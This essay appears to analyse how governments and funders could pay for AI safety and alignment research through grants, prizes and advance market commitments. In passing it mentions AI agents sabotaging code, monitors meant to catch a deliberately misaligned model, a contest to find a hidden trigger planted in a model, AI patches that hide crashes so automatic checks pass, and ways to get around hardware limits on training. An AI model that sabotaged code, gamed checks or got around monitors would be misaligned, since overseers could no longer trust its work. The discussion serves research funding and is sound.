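GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026. They include MIT, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon, but also universities that seldom receive AI safety funding, such as Dakota State University, Middle Tennessee State University, Texas Southern University and the University of West Florida. Stanford, which has several Alignment Project winners, isn't on the list, and neither are Princeton and Caltech.

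The list shows who is interested, which tells us less than who wins. If a round of AI Forge makes five awards (a guess, since DARPA said only that it expected "several" a year), 124 of the 129 universities will get nothing, and all five awards could go to places like MIT.

It is too early to judge AI Forge. Its website showed no active projects in late August, DARPA's program page listed no winners in late October, and neither DARPA nor Riverside Research seems to have announced any by early December. Some awards may exist without an announcement, because Riverside Research signs them as subcontracts, which public records often miss. Either way, AI Forge has not been faster than the Alignment Project, an ordinary grant program that took just over six months from its launch to announcing its winners.

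Calls should open about every six months, so universities that lose or skip one round can apply in the next. This schedule could be one of the program's best features for newcomers if DARPA keeps to it.

### Who can change course

| | Safeguarded AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The program manager, in a published thesis | Frontier companies and government agencies |
| Who may lead projects | Depends on the call: companies, universities, nonprofits and sometimes individuals | US universities and military academies |
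| Who picks the winners | ARIA, with advice from outside reviewers | The Governing Council |
| Size of award | £2.75 million on average for cybersecurity | Up to $1.5 million in the first round |
| Checks during the work | Eight-week sprints in cybersecurity, a decision after one year for the main software projects | None published before the final demonstration |

Safeguarded AI follows the traditional DARPA model more closely than DARPA's own program does. Dalrymple could back an unpopular idea, recruit people who had never worked on AI safety, and drop part of the plan when he changed his mind. A committee of 13 agencies and eight companies would probably have rejected a program built on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. It would also have taken longer to admit that part of the plan was outdated.

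AI Forge is less exposed to one person's mistakes than Safeguarded AI. If its program manager, Matthew Marge, left, the challenges and the council would remain. Its 12-month awards also limit how much money a bad project can waste, so it has less need for someone who can stop work halfway. But alignment problems that take three years don't fit into one award, unless the team can win again.

Because the field moves so fast, funders will often have to drop topics that looked sensible when they published the call. The harm depends mostly on what they have already asked applicants to do. ARIA dropped a competition after asking for up to 50 pages and £3.6 million in pledges. Few people would have minded if it had required only five pages.

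## Prizes and challenge competitions

The sponsor of an inducement prize announces the goal and the judging rule in advance, and keeps the money if nobody succeeds. Contestants do the research before anyone pays them. This is a greater demand than in ARIA's cancelled competition, which required months of preparation from applicants and paid only some of them for it.

### Who can afford to enter

A team has a financial reason to enter if

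*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *c* is the cost of taking part.

Suppose a government offers £5 million for the monitor that best catches AI agents sabotaging code, and a serious entry costs £250,000. If ten equally good teams enter, each wins £500,000 on average, twice what it spends, so more teams will join. With 20 teams, average winnings fall to £250,000, which just covers the cost, so a 21st team would expect to lose money.

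Together the 20 teams spend £5 million. If they all try the same method, one £250,000 entry would have been enough, and the other £4.75 million pays for duplicate work. The teams waste less if they try different methods, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed.

The government could have spent the same £5 million on 20 grants of £250,000. With a prize, it pays only for success, but the 19 losing teams each lose the £250,000 they spent. A frontier lab could easily absorb that loss. A nonprofit with a budget of £1 million would be risking a quarter of it on a 5% chance of winning, and an independent researcher would need a backer. That backer would have to guess who is likely to win, and one of the main reasons to offer a prize is to avoid having to make that guess.

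A strong incumbent also discourages other teams from entering. If a lab enters with a 50% chance of winning, the other teams are competing for a combined expected prize of £2.5 million, and only ten of them will enter.

The sponsor can reduce the risk by running the competition in stages. Suppose it first asks for a rough prototype that costs £20,000 to build, then picks four finalists, pays each one's £250,000 costs and offers a final prize of £4 million. The budget is still £5 million. A finalist can expect to win £1 million on average, so the first stage is worth entering until there are 200 teams. The total amount of work is the same, but a losing team loses £20,000 instead of £250,000.

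Prizes also bring publicity and customers, which the formula leaves out. When the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for private spaceflight, 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for it, according to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011). The teams spent an average of about $4 million each, ten times their average winnings.

### What prizes have attracted

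Brunt and colleagues studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions for better farm machinery, which drew 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. On average, the cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, and entrants cared a great deal about the society's approval. Doubling the prize money brought 7% more entries, while each extra medal brought 12% more.

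The best evidence on whether the prizes affected innovation comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated them through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule and so could not steer them toward fields that were already advancing quickly. In those years, offering an extra medal led to about 8% more patents in that type of machinery. Over the whole century, however, the researchers found no clear effect on patents.

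The 2011 draft concluded that inventors had not simply moved from other kinds of machinery. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), attributes part of the gain to such moves. An alignment funder might be happy with that movement if the people came from a less neglected field.

Newcomers seem to have benefited from these contests, since some established manufacturers complained in 1855 that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition". But testing the machines properly cost the society £2,000 a year by the 1870s, and expense was a major reason it later held fewer competitions.

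A modern equivalent is InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems that their own laboratories have mostly failed to solve. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 of these problems, with an average prize of about $30,000. Contestants solved 49 of them (30%). About 240 people read the full description of a typical problem, and ten submitted a solution. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had written them.

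Outsiders did slightly better than specialists. Contestants rated the problem's distance from their own field on a seven-point scale, and each extra point raised the odds of winning by about 3%. Women were also more likely to win, though only seven of the winners in the survey were women. With 39 winners in total, the safest conclusion is that coming from another field was no handicap. Most of these outsiders were not amateurs, since 65% of those surveyed had PhDs. They were more like the economists the Alignment Project recruited than like a 25-year-old with no publications.

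InnoCentive's contests also took contestants little work. Nearly three-quarters of the winners built on solutions that they or someone else had already found. Contestants spent an average of 43 hours on an entry, or roughly 1,400 hours across all contestants for each problem solved. In the earlier example of a grant competition, applicants spent 960 hours per award on proposals alone.

More contestants do not always produce a better winner. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analyzes 9,661 contests on TopCoder, where programmers in separate virtual rooms race to solve the same problem. The number of people in a room varied partly because some didn't show up, which makes the contests almost an experiment on the effect of room size.

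Each extra rival lowered the average score by about 5 points, from an average of 283, presumably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The winning score also fell by about 5 points per extra rival when the problem was of a single familiar type, but it rose by about 2 points when the problem combined several types and the best approach was unclear.

This suggests that a funder should invite a few teams when the job is well understood, such as making an existing evaluation run faster, and open the contest to everyone when nobody knows what will work. Nearly all the rooms in the study had 15 to 20 people, so it gives little evidence about the effect of going from 20 contestants to 200.

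### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest recent government prize in a field close to AI safety. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with the health agency ARPA-H. Teams competed for $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* page, by building AI systems that find and fix security flaws in open-source software without human help.

DARPA first planned to support some teams through the small-business research program described earlier. In December 2023 it replaced that plan with a prize for small businesses, and in March 2024 it gave seven companies $1 million each to develop their systems. Everyone else could join an open track by submitting a five-page technical plan, and DARPA automatically moved the small businesses that did not win into that track. DARPA called the $1 million a prize, but companies received it before their systems had competed, so it worked more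 like a grant.

In August 2024, 42 teams competed in the semifinal. (CyberScoop counts 90, perhaps including some that registered but never competed.) DARPA's experts had planted flaws in five widely used programs, and the teams' systems found 37% of them. The top seven teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. DARPA (2024) announced that, to accept the money, they had to agree to release their systems as open source.

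The table combines DARPA's list of prizes with the final scores from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the challenge by organizers, finalists and other researchers.

| Finalist | $1 million small-business award | Score in the final | Total prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | No | 392.8 | $6 million |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | 219.4 | $6 million |
| Theori | No | 210.7 | $3.5 million |
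| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | No | 153.7 | $2 million |
| Shellphish | Yes | 135.9 | $3 million |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Yes | 105.0 | $3 million |
| Lacrosse | Yes | 9.6 | $3 million |

Four of the seven companies that DARPA funded early reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 or so teams. DARPA may have picked stronger teams, or the money may have helped them, and the results don't show which. In the final, the three teams without early funding averaged 252 points, and the other four averaged 117. The three had beaten far more rivals to get there, which probably explains some of the gap. If DARPA had let in only the companies it funded early, it would have missed the winner, a team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities.

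DARPA paid out $21 million of the $29.5 million (71%) before the final began, so the challenge was closer to the staged competition in the earlier example than to a single big prize. The early payments also help explain how small teams could afford two years of work.

### What the final measured

The seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

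They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That figure covers only computing and AI models during the final, where all seven teams together spent about $359,000, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It excludes the two years of development that the prizes helped pay for.

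Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably helped cause both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems to fail partway through. Lacrosse's system stopped when its main computer ran out of memory. They estimate that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Rewarding reliability is useful if the sponsor wants working tools, but it makes the scores a poor guide to who had the best ideas.

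The scoring rule was designed to reward what helps a software developer. A working fix earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Linking related findings could add up to seven points if the links were correct and subtract up to seven if they were wrong. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and wrong ones reduced the team's total.

Only about a third of Theori's fixes were correct, and the resulting penalty took 16.3 points off its score. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so without the penalty it would have come second and won another $1.5 million.

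DARPA also improved the rules. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a fix only if its own system had proved that the flaw existed, which was unfair to teams that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. DARPA dropped this requirement for the final, and the organizers held three unscored rounds beforehand so that they and the teams could find problems.

### After the competition

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that, despite the open-source rule, all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on the competition's own cloud setup. They built software to run the systems elsewhere, and the winning system then found ten new bugs. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has hosted this software since April 2026, according to Diecks (2026) in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. It also hosts the fourth-placed system.

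DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for using the systems on important real software, and capped payments at $10,000 per piece of software and $200,000 per finalist. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, so each cost the agencies at most about $17,000. Some of the systems have also found bugs in the Linux kernel, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

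An alignment funder could write this stage into the rules from the start, for example by holding back a fifth of the prize until a group that didn't build the winning monitor has installed it and got similar results.

### Lessons from the vehicle races

DARPA had already mixed funded and unfunded teams in its races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the first vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course, but none got farther than about seven miles. It doubled the prize for a second race the next year, which five vehicles finished and Stanford won.

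Brunt and colleagues describe how the Royal Agricultural Society's judges withheld a gold medal in 1877 because no machine for binding sheaves worked well enough, then awarded it a year later to an improved machine. A sponsor should probably expect to run a difficult contest more than once.

DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to build vehicles for its 2007 race through a mock city, and other teams entered at their own expense. Funded teams from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Virginia Tech took all three prizes. But in the AI Cyber Challenge, two of the top three teams had no early funding.

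DARPA had already run two races before its 2007 contest, and it knew Carnegie Mellon and Stanford were good because they had taken the top places in 2005. An alignment funder that wants newcomers could also start with a cheap open contest, then give grants to the people who do well in it. Those people would become the next repeat winners, so the funder would need to keep the open contest running to find more newcomers.

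### Prizes for alignment

Alignment researchers have tried prizes on a small scale. In early 2022 the nonprofit Alignment Research Center asked for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Nobody solved the problem. The researchers judged each proposal by looking for a case in which it would fail. This took experts' time but didn't require defining a solution in advance.

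The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, had a goal that was much easier to check. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which large language models do worse than small ones, and judges could test an entry by running it on models of different sizes. Eleven tasks won prizes, all in the lowest tier. Google researchers then tried the tasks on a larger model, and performance kept getting worse on only four of the 11. The contest's results held for the models of the day but became outdated as quickly as those of the evaluations described earlier.

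Governments have tried bounties, which pay a small prize for each acceptable piece of work. In early 2024 the Pentagon paid members of the public to find biased answers from a language model. Later that year Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered bounties for new evaluations of AI agents. It asked people to propose a test before building it, which limited how much work a newcomer could waste. A bounty can have many winners, so it leads to less duplicated work than a single prize, but it suits small jobs better than long research projects.

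In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily check a solution, and publicity will attract contestants. Public prizes are a poor fit for sensitive work. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize. A panel of researchers could instead award billions of dollars once they agreed that the problem was solved, but Delaney thinks progress will come in many steps and that one big prize at the end would be a mistake.

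Delaney finds AI control more promising. A sponsor could pay for a monitor, built on a weak model, that catches a deliberately misaligned strong model often enough within a fixed computing budget. Parts of interpretability might also suit prizes. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to find a hidden trigger that Jane Street had put into a model. The organizers of such a contest know the answer, so judging is easy. But interpretability changes fast, and a prize for a particular method could be out of date in a year.

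Delaney also suggests that prizes suit funders whose investments are growing quickly, because the funder pays later. A reader objected that contestants may have equally good uses for the money now, so a later payment would be worth less to them too. The argument is weak for governments, which don't usually earn such returns. Later payment also hurts contestants with the least cash.

Prizes also give contestants a reason to hide early results, failed attempts and useful software from one another until the contest ends. Alignment is a young field whose researchers normally publish much of this, so a large prize could slow down work that was going well without it.

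### Gaming the judging rule

Any fixed rule encourages people to satisfy the rule instead of the goal. Zhang and colleagues gave software flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge to two AI tools, the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code and a simple patching agent from the winning team's system. They collected the fixes that passed every automatic check, meaning the software still worked and the original attack failed. Experts who read these fixes rejected 38% of those from one tool and 46% of those from the other. Some of the rejected fixes hid the crash without repairing its cause. These failures occurred in software security, where success is much easier to define than in alignment.

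A monitor that falls short of the target can also win by luck. Suppose the £5 million goes to a monitor that catches at least 90 of 100 sabotage attempts, and each of the 20 monitors really catches 85%. Each has about a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 88%. With 1,000 attempts and a target of 900, that chance falls below one in a thousand. A longer test costs more to write but makes the sponsor less likely to pay for a monitor that isn't good enough.

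Contestants could exploit a monitor test in other ways. If one AI model writes all the sabotage, a monitor might learn that model's habits, such as how it names variables, and miss sabotage written by other models. The sponsor should therefore keep the test secret, limit how often teams can submit, and include attacks from models the contestants have never seen. It could also let contestants attack one another's entries. On TopCoder, programmers lose points if a rival finds a mistake in their solution. Rivals have a strong incentive to look, and the sponsor doesn't have to pay them.

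Alignment is hard to specify, so a common suggestion is to split it into smaller problems whose solutions people can check. For example, a sponsor might ask for a method that detects lies in ten models that researchers have trained to lie about known facts, rather than ask how to keep a model honest. Delaney suggests offering prizes for partial results on the condition that winners share them, which would also reduce duplicate work.

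Dividing an alignment problem into smaller prize problems will help only if the solutions can be combined to solve the larger one. Jeppesen and Lakhani note that a poorly defined problem is hard to divide because nobody knows how the parts affect one another. A method that detects lies researchers trained into a model may not detect lies a model learned without their intending it. Prizes therefore make most sense for pieces that would be useful alone, such as a better monitor. For the rest, governments can use grants or a program manager to pay people to define the problem.

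### Entries written by AI

AI makes entering a contest cheaper, which helps teams with little money. According to Zhang and colleagues, AI wrote more than 90% of the code for the team that placed fourth in the AI Cyber Challenge. The team was among the smallest in the final and had no early funding.

But lower entry costs attract more entries. If AI cuts the cost of entering the £5 million competition from £250,000 to £25,000, the entry condition predicts 200 teams instead of 20. If an expert needs a week to examine each monitor, judging would take 200 weeks, or about four years. Automatic scoring can narrow the field to ten finalists for experts to study, though it will favor entries that game the score. A contest judged entirely by experts, like the one on latent knowledge, has no automatic filter.

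The extra entries may not bring many new ideas either. The TopCoder result on difficult problems depends on people trying different approaches, and 200 teams that ask the same two or three AI models for help may try much the same thing. Frontier labs would have a further advantage if they could use stronger, unreleased models. Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to people outside the labs, partly because cash motivates outsiders more.

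To discourage careless entries, the Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members a small fee and refunded it if the judges thought the machine was genuinely new, even if it didn't work. An alignment funder could do the same with a deposit of about £100 and waive it for people who can't pay.

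## Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to subsidize each unit of a product that does not exist yet, and pays only as customers buy it. Unlike a prize, which pays only for solving a problem, the commitment also pays a company to make the solution in quantity and sell it at a price people can afford.

Kremer and Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for diseases such as malaria. Most people who need a malaria vaccine live in countries that can't pay much for one, so drug companies have little reason to develop it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the theory and its first large test in *Advance Market Commitments*. They helped design that test, so they aren't neutral judges of how it went.

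### When a developer will invest

Suppose donors want a new vaccine for poor countries. They set aside $300 million, specify what the vaccine must do, and appoint an independent judge to decide whether a product qualifies. A firm whose vaccine qualifies collects a $3 subsidy on each of its first 100 million doses, on top of the price the countries pay. In return, it agrees never to charge the countries more than $3 a dose, even after the subsidy runs out.

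The firm will invest if

*p* × [*S* + *N* × (*k* − *c*)] > *F*,

where *p* is its chance of success, *S* is the total subsidy, *N* is the number of doses it expects to sell, *k* is the ceiling price, *c* is the cost of making a dose, and *F* is the cost of the research and the factory.

Say *F* is $200 million, the chance of success is 50%, and the firm expects to sell 200 million doses that cost $2 each to make. Sales at the ceiling price would earn it $200 million, and the subsidy another $300 million. Half of $500 million is $250 million, so the firm goes ahead. Without the fund it would expect to earn only $100 million and would stay out. (The formula ignores the years between spending the money and earning it back, which would raise the subsidy the firm needs.)

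The promise has to be binding because the firm loses its bargaining power once it has built the factory. A government could then offer $2.10 a dose, and the firm would do better to accept than to leave the factory idle, even though it would earn only $20 million on an investment of $200 million. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm that expects it won't build the factory. If the firm thinks there is even a 40% chance that a later government will cancel the subsidy, its expected earnings fall to $190 million, less than the investment, and it stays out.

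If the donors offer too little, say $150 million, the firm expects $175 million and the donors get no vaccine. Offering too much wastes some money, but a vaccine is usually worth far more than it costs, so underpaying is the worse mistake. Kremer and colleagues calculated in one case that a price of $3.50 a dose was better than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that firms would refuse to take part. They note that the exact figure depends on what else the donors could do with the savings.

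If the specification is too loose, a vaccine might pass every test and still be useless in a village clinic because it needs extremely cold storage. One protection is to make the countries that receive the vaccine pay part of the price, since they won't buy something they can't use.

If the fund simply pays per dose, a firm with no competitors can build a small factory and collect the whole $300 million slowly. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), by the same three economists, models this problem and proposes giving each firm a share of the fund in proportion to the yearly supply it promises.

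A funder that wants several suppliers has to offer more money because competition lowers each firm's expected revenue, especially when the research is risky. Suppose a second firm with the same costs and the same 50% chance of success enters the example, and the two split the sales and the subsidy if both succeed. Each now expects $187.5 million and would rather stay out.

### What happened with the pneumococcal vaccine

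In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. GAVI, an international organization that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the program from 2009. Firms competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. GAVI expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each firm got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply.

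In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, and they later promised more. The first promise covered 15% of the expected need, which entitled each company to a $225 million subsidy. A company would earn another $1.05 billion if it sold all 300 million doses from that first promise at the ceiling price.

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. The economists' best estimate is that it had saved 700,000 lives by 2020. The price had fallen to $2.90 a dose, while the US government paid $137.

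Nobody knows, however, how much of the vaccine's results the commitment caused. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries in 2007, and vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials, so most of the research was finished. The commitment could still have persuaded firms to build bigger factories, and there is better evidence for that.

Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. The pneumococcal vaccine's coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But the two vaccines could have spread at different speeds for other reasons. A public review of the paper, *Unjournal Evals*, described such estimates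 as "spreadsheet empirics", and its closing note called for checks on their robustness.

The commitment did little to broaden the range of suppliers. For nine years the only suppliers were two of the world's largest drug companies, which could pay for trials and factories long before the subsidy arrived. The Serum Institute of India, which qualified in 2019 with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2 a dose, is also a big manufacturer and had substantial push funding. GAVI still had $262 million of the fund uncommitted at that point, which may have encouraged the company to enter. Holding money back gives late entrants a chance, but it can also delay vaccines and weaken the incentive to be first.

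Established firms have an advantage even before the competition starts. A company whose product is nearly ready has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and it will push for a specification that fits its own product and excludes its rivals'. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and then compete for the money.

### Carbon removal and the small first purchase

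Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, adapted the idea for companies that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. It launched in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic have since raised the total to $1.8 billion.

Frontier buys carbon removal in two ways. It can prepurchase a small amount from an early-stage company for $500,000 up front. More mature companies can sign an offtake, a binding contract of about $10 million to $50 million that pays an agreed price if and when they deliver, according to Frontier's *Prepurchase RFP* (2024).

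A company can move from a prepurchase to an offtake. NULIFE, a Canadian firm that turns biological waste into oil and stores it underground, got a prepurchase in 2024. By December 2025 it had delivered more than half of the promised tons, and then signed a $44.2 million offtake for 122,000 tons (Frontier (2025)). Vaulted Deep, which injects sludgy waste underground, delivered 1,666 tons under a prepurchase before it signed a $58.3 million contract.

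This design reached newcomers far better than the vaccine program did. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that Frontier's buyers were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases. Most of the money still goes to more mature companies through offtake agreements, which accounted for $254 million of the $264 million contracted in 2025, although Frontier was the first offtake buyer for five of the seven companies that signed them (Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026)).

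Delivery has been slow. By October 2026, buyers had contracted for about 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or $370 a ton, and suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of that, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Across the industry, suppliers had delivered only about 2.5% of the tons sold when Frontier signed a 2025 deal reported in Latitude Media's *Frontier just backed a startup pitching CDR plus energy to data centers*. Offtake buyers lose little money when a plant opens late because they haven't paid yet, but the supplier has to find the cash in the meantime.

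Approved outside organizations certify the tons of carbon removal that suppliers deliver under offtakes, following published rules for each technology (Frontier's *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake*). For small prepurchases, Frontier relies on its own scientific review, so young companies don't have to go through certification.

In theory, any firm that meets the specification gets the subsidy, as in the vaccine example. Frontier instead examined more than 500 companies and negotiated contracts with the ones it liked, so it still has to guess which companies will succeed, much as a program manager does. It can reach newcomers partly because it is willing to risk small sums on those guesses.

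Frontier worries most about who will buy carbon removal after its money runs out. It now plans 10 to 15 larger contracts and will favor places where government policy is likely to cover the cost by the time the contracts end.

### The guaranteed customer in defense

Defense contractors worry less about that because a successful research project can lead to years of government orders. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2024) found that government research contracts lead companies to invest more of their own money in research. Microeconomic Insights explains that companies do this because they hope to face less competition when the government later buys the product.

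The prospect of a protected market attracts investment, but the protection also keeps out the next newcomer, which is a problem for a funder that wants breadth. The prototype agreements described earlier involve the same trade-off, since the Pentagon can buy a successful prototype in quantity without another competition. A funder could reduce this problem by guaranteeing to buy a fixed number of units and then reopening the competition, as long as the guaranteed purchases cover the developer's investment.

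### Which alignment work comes in units

An advance market commitment needs a product that can be counted, a way to judge it, and ideally a customer who will keep buying it. The table applies these criteria to four kinds of work.

| Work | What the funder could count | Who could judge it | Who might keep buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that stop a data center from training new models | Devices installed | Engineers who try to defeat them | Data center operators, if a law or treaty requires it |
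| Monitors for AI agents | Licenses in use | A tester with secret sabotage attempts | Companies that run agents |
| Evaluations of frontier models | Finished reports | Government specialists, with difficulty | Labs, governments and insurers |
| Theories of how to keep models honest | Nothing obvious | Other researchers, over years | Nobody, since published ideas are free |

Monitors suit advance market commitments fairly well. A government could promise £1,000 for each of the first 10,000 licenses that companies buy for a monitor that passes a secret test, if the developer agrees never to charge customers more than £500. That would cost at most £10 million. The customers' payment serves the same purpose as the countries' share of the vaccine price, because a bank won't pay for a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. The judge would have to repeat the test regularly as AI agents find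 new ways to misbehave.

Unlike vaccines, monitors are software, so they need no factory and each extra copy costs almost nothing to produce. The best-supported benefit of the vaccine commitment, faster growth in manufacturing capacity, therefore hardly applies to them. The subsidy would have to work by encouraging research or by getting companies to adopt monitors sooner.

Evaluations are a harder case because evaluators who depend on the labs for business have a reason not to upset them. If the government subsidized each report that a lab bought, it could end up rewarding lenient evaluators. It would do better to subsidize reports bought by insurers or companies that use the model, or to hire the evaluators itself through the tenders described earlier.

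The market for evaluations is also small. If ten companies each released four major models a year and paid $500,000 for each evaluation, evaluators would earn a total of $20 million a year. A new evaluator with one large customer would be in much the same position as the vaccine firm with its finished factory, because the customer could push the price down after the evaluator had hired its experts.

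Britain has so far chosen push funding for the AI assurance market. Its AI Assurance Innovation Fund will spend £11 million on new ways to check AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Grants can help a firm build a tool but don't give it customers, and researchers at Imperial College London found that limits on demand as well as supply are holding the market back.

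Basic alignment research fails the test almost completely. Its upfront costs are high, competitors can copy its ideas, and some approaches need scientific breakthroughs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that public grants remain essential for this kind of exploratory work.

If a funder paid researchers each time a lab trained a model with their method, it would need to know how labs train their models and which of several overlapping methods produced the improvement. It would also pay nothing for a proof that a popular method can't work, which might be the most useful result.

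*Pulling on AI safety with money* expresses uncertainty about how much good extra push funding does and argues that the profit motive could build effective safety organizations. That seems plausible for products such as monitors, but less so for basic research, which doesn't yet produce anything to sell.

### A promise to buy devices for data centers

In July 2026 Delaney suggested an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that would restrict existing data centers to inference, or running models that are already trained. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country would want proof that the other's data centers were serving customers rather than secretly training more powerful models.

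One approach is a device that limits the traffic to and from each rack of computers. Machines training a large model together have to keep exchanging updates to it, which takes much more traffic than sending a chatbot's answers. If the device limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, sending a one-terabyte update would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training would become extremely slow, but customers would notice little. Developers could try to get around the limit with training methods that need less communication, so the device might also have to record traffic or check a sample of the work.

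Delaney thinks this is the most promising area for pull funding because engineers can specify much of what they need in detail. The costs also look manageable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

Suppose a government's first commitment is to buy 5,000 units of a new device at $40,000 each. The device would cost $50 million to develop, with a 40% chance of success, and $10,000 per unit to make. Success would bring the developer $150 million before development costs. Its expected return is therefore $60 million, which is more than the cost of development, so it goes ahead. The government pays $200 million if the device works and nothing if it doesn't.

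The developer would depend heavily on that promise, because Plan A puts the chance of such an agreement at only 5% to 20%. If the chance is 10%, the later market would have to offer $1.25 billion in profit to justify the same investment without government help. The government might end up with 5,000 devices that nobody is obliged to install.

The technology may also be too young. The Plan A team expects to need one or two years to get the monitoring technology ready, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The American think tank IFP says that none of the methods is mature and that barely 50 people work on them worldwide. Milton, who runs a company that builds such systems and discloses his interest, estimates that funders have spent less than £15 million on this research so far and that only about 15 engineers work on it full time (tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be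 AI verification*). That £15 million is about a tenth of the $200 million in the example.

A specification written now could lock in the wrong design. IFP recommends starting with shared test hardware, a pilot data center, and prizes for well-defined parts of the problem. The shared hardware would matter a great deal to newcomers, because a single rack of advanced AI computers can cost more than $3 million, and a developer without one could not test whether its device worked.

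Judging would also be harder than in the vaccine program, because a country or company bound by an agreement has a reason to cheat. IFP suggests giving teams small clusters of AI chips and paying them to break mock agreements without getting caught. A purchase commitment could pay only for devices that survive such a contest.

After that, the government could copy Frontier by paying several small firms $500,000 or more each for early devices and saving the large contract for designs that prove reliable. These devices could give alignment researchers more time, though they aren't strictly alignment research.

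### Demand created by law

Governments can also create customers by requiring companies to buy something, so that companies pay instead of taxpayers. The proposed US Secure AI Act of 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to give the National Security Agency access to them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The law firm also describes reports that the Treasury Secretary has discussed a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

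Neither idea necessarily creates a market for new evaluators. If the agency's own staff examine the models, outside firms sell nothing unless the agency hires them. An industry body might buy more tests, but the labs would have a say in who runs them.

A proposal from Fathom would create a market more directly. The government would authorize independent organizations to verify AI systems, and courts would presume that a company that passed had taken enough care unless someone showed otherwise. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* reports that Fathom also expects companies to want verification to get insurance and attract customers. The scheme would need to stop companies from choosing the easiest verifier, for example by having the government assign verifiers.

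*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explores another route, a law requiring AI developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for research that makes accidents less likely. The mandate might concentrate this research in a single organization, which would solve the copying problem because the insurers would share both the cost and the results. But a newcomer with an unusual idea could take it only to that organization.

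Laws can last longer than a fund, but developers can't borrow much against a bill that may never pass. A government that expects to require evaluations in three years could promise to buy a fixed number of them before then, as Frontier does with carbon removal while it waits for climate policy. The rules for approving evaluators would matter as much as the money. If they required five years of experience testing frontier models, few firms would qualify besides those that governments and labs already use.

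## Computing power, model access, payment terms and lab co-funding

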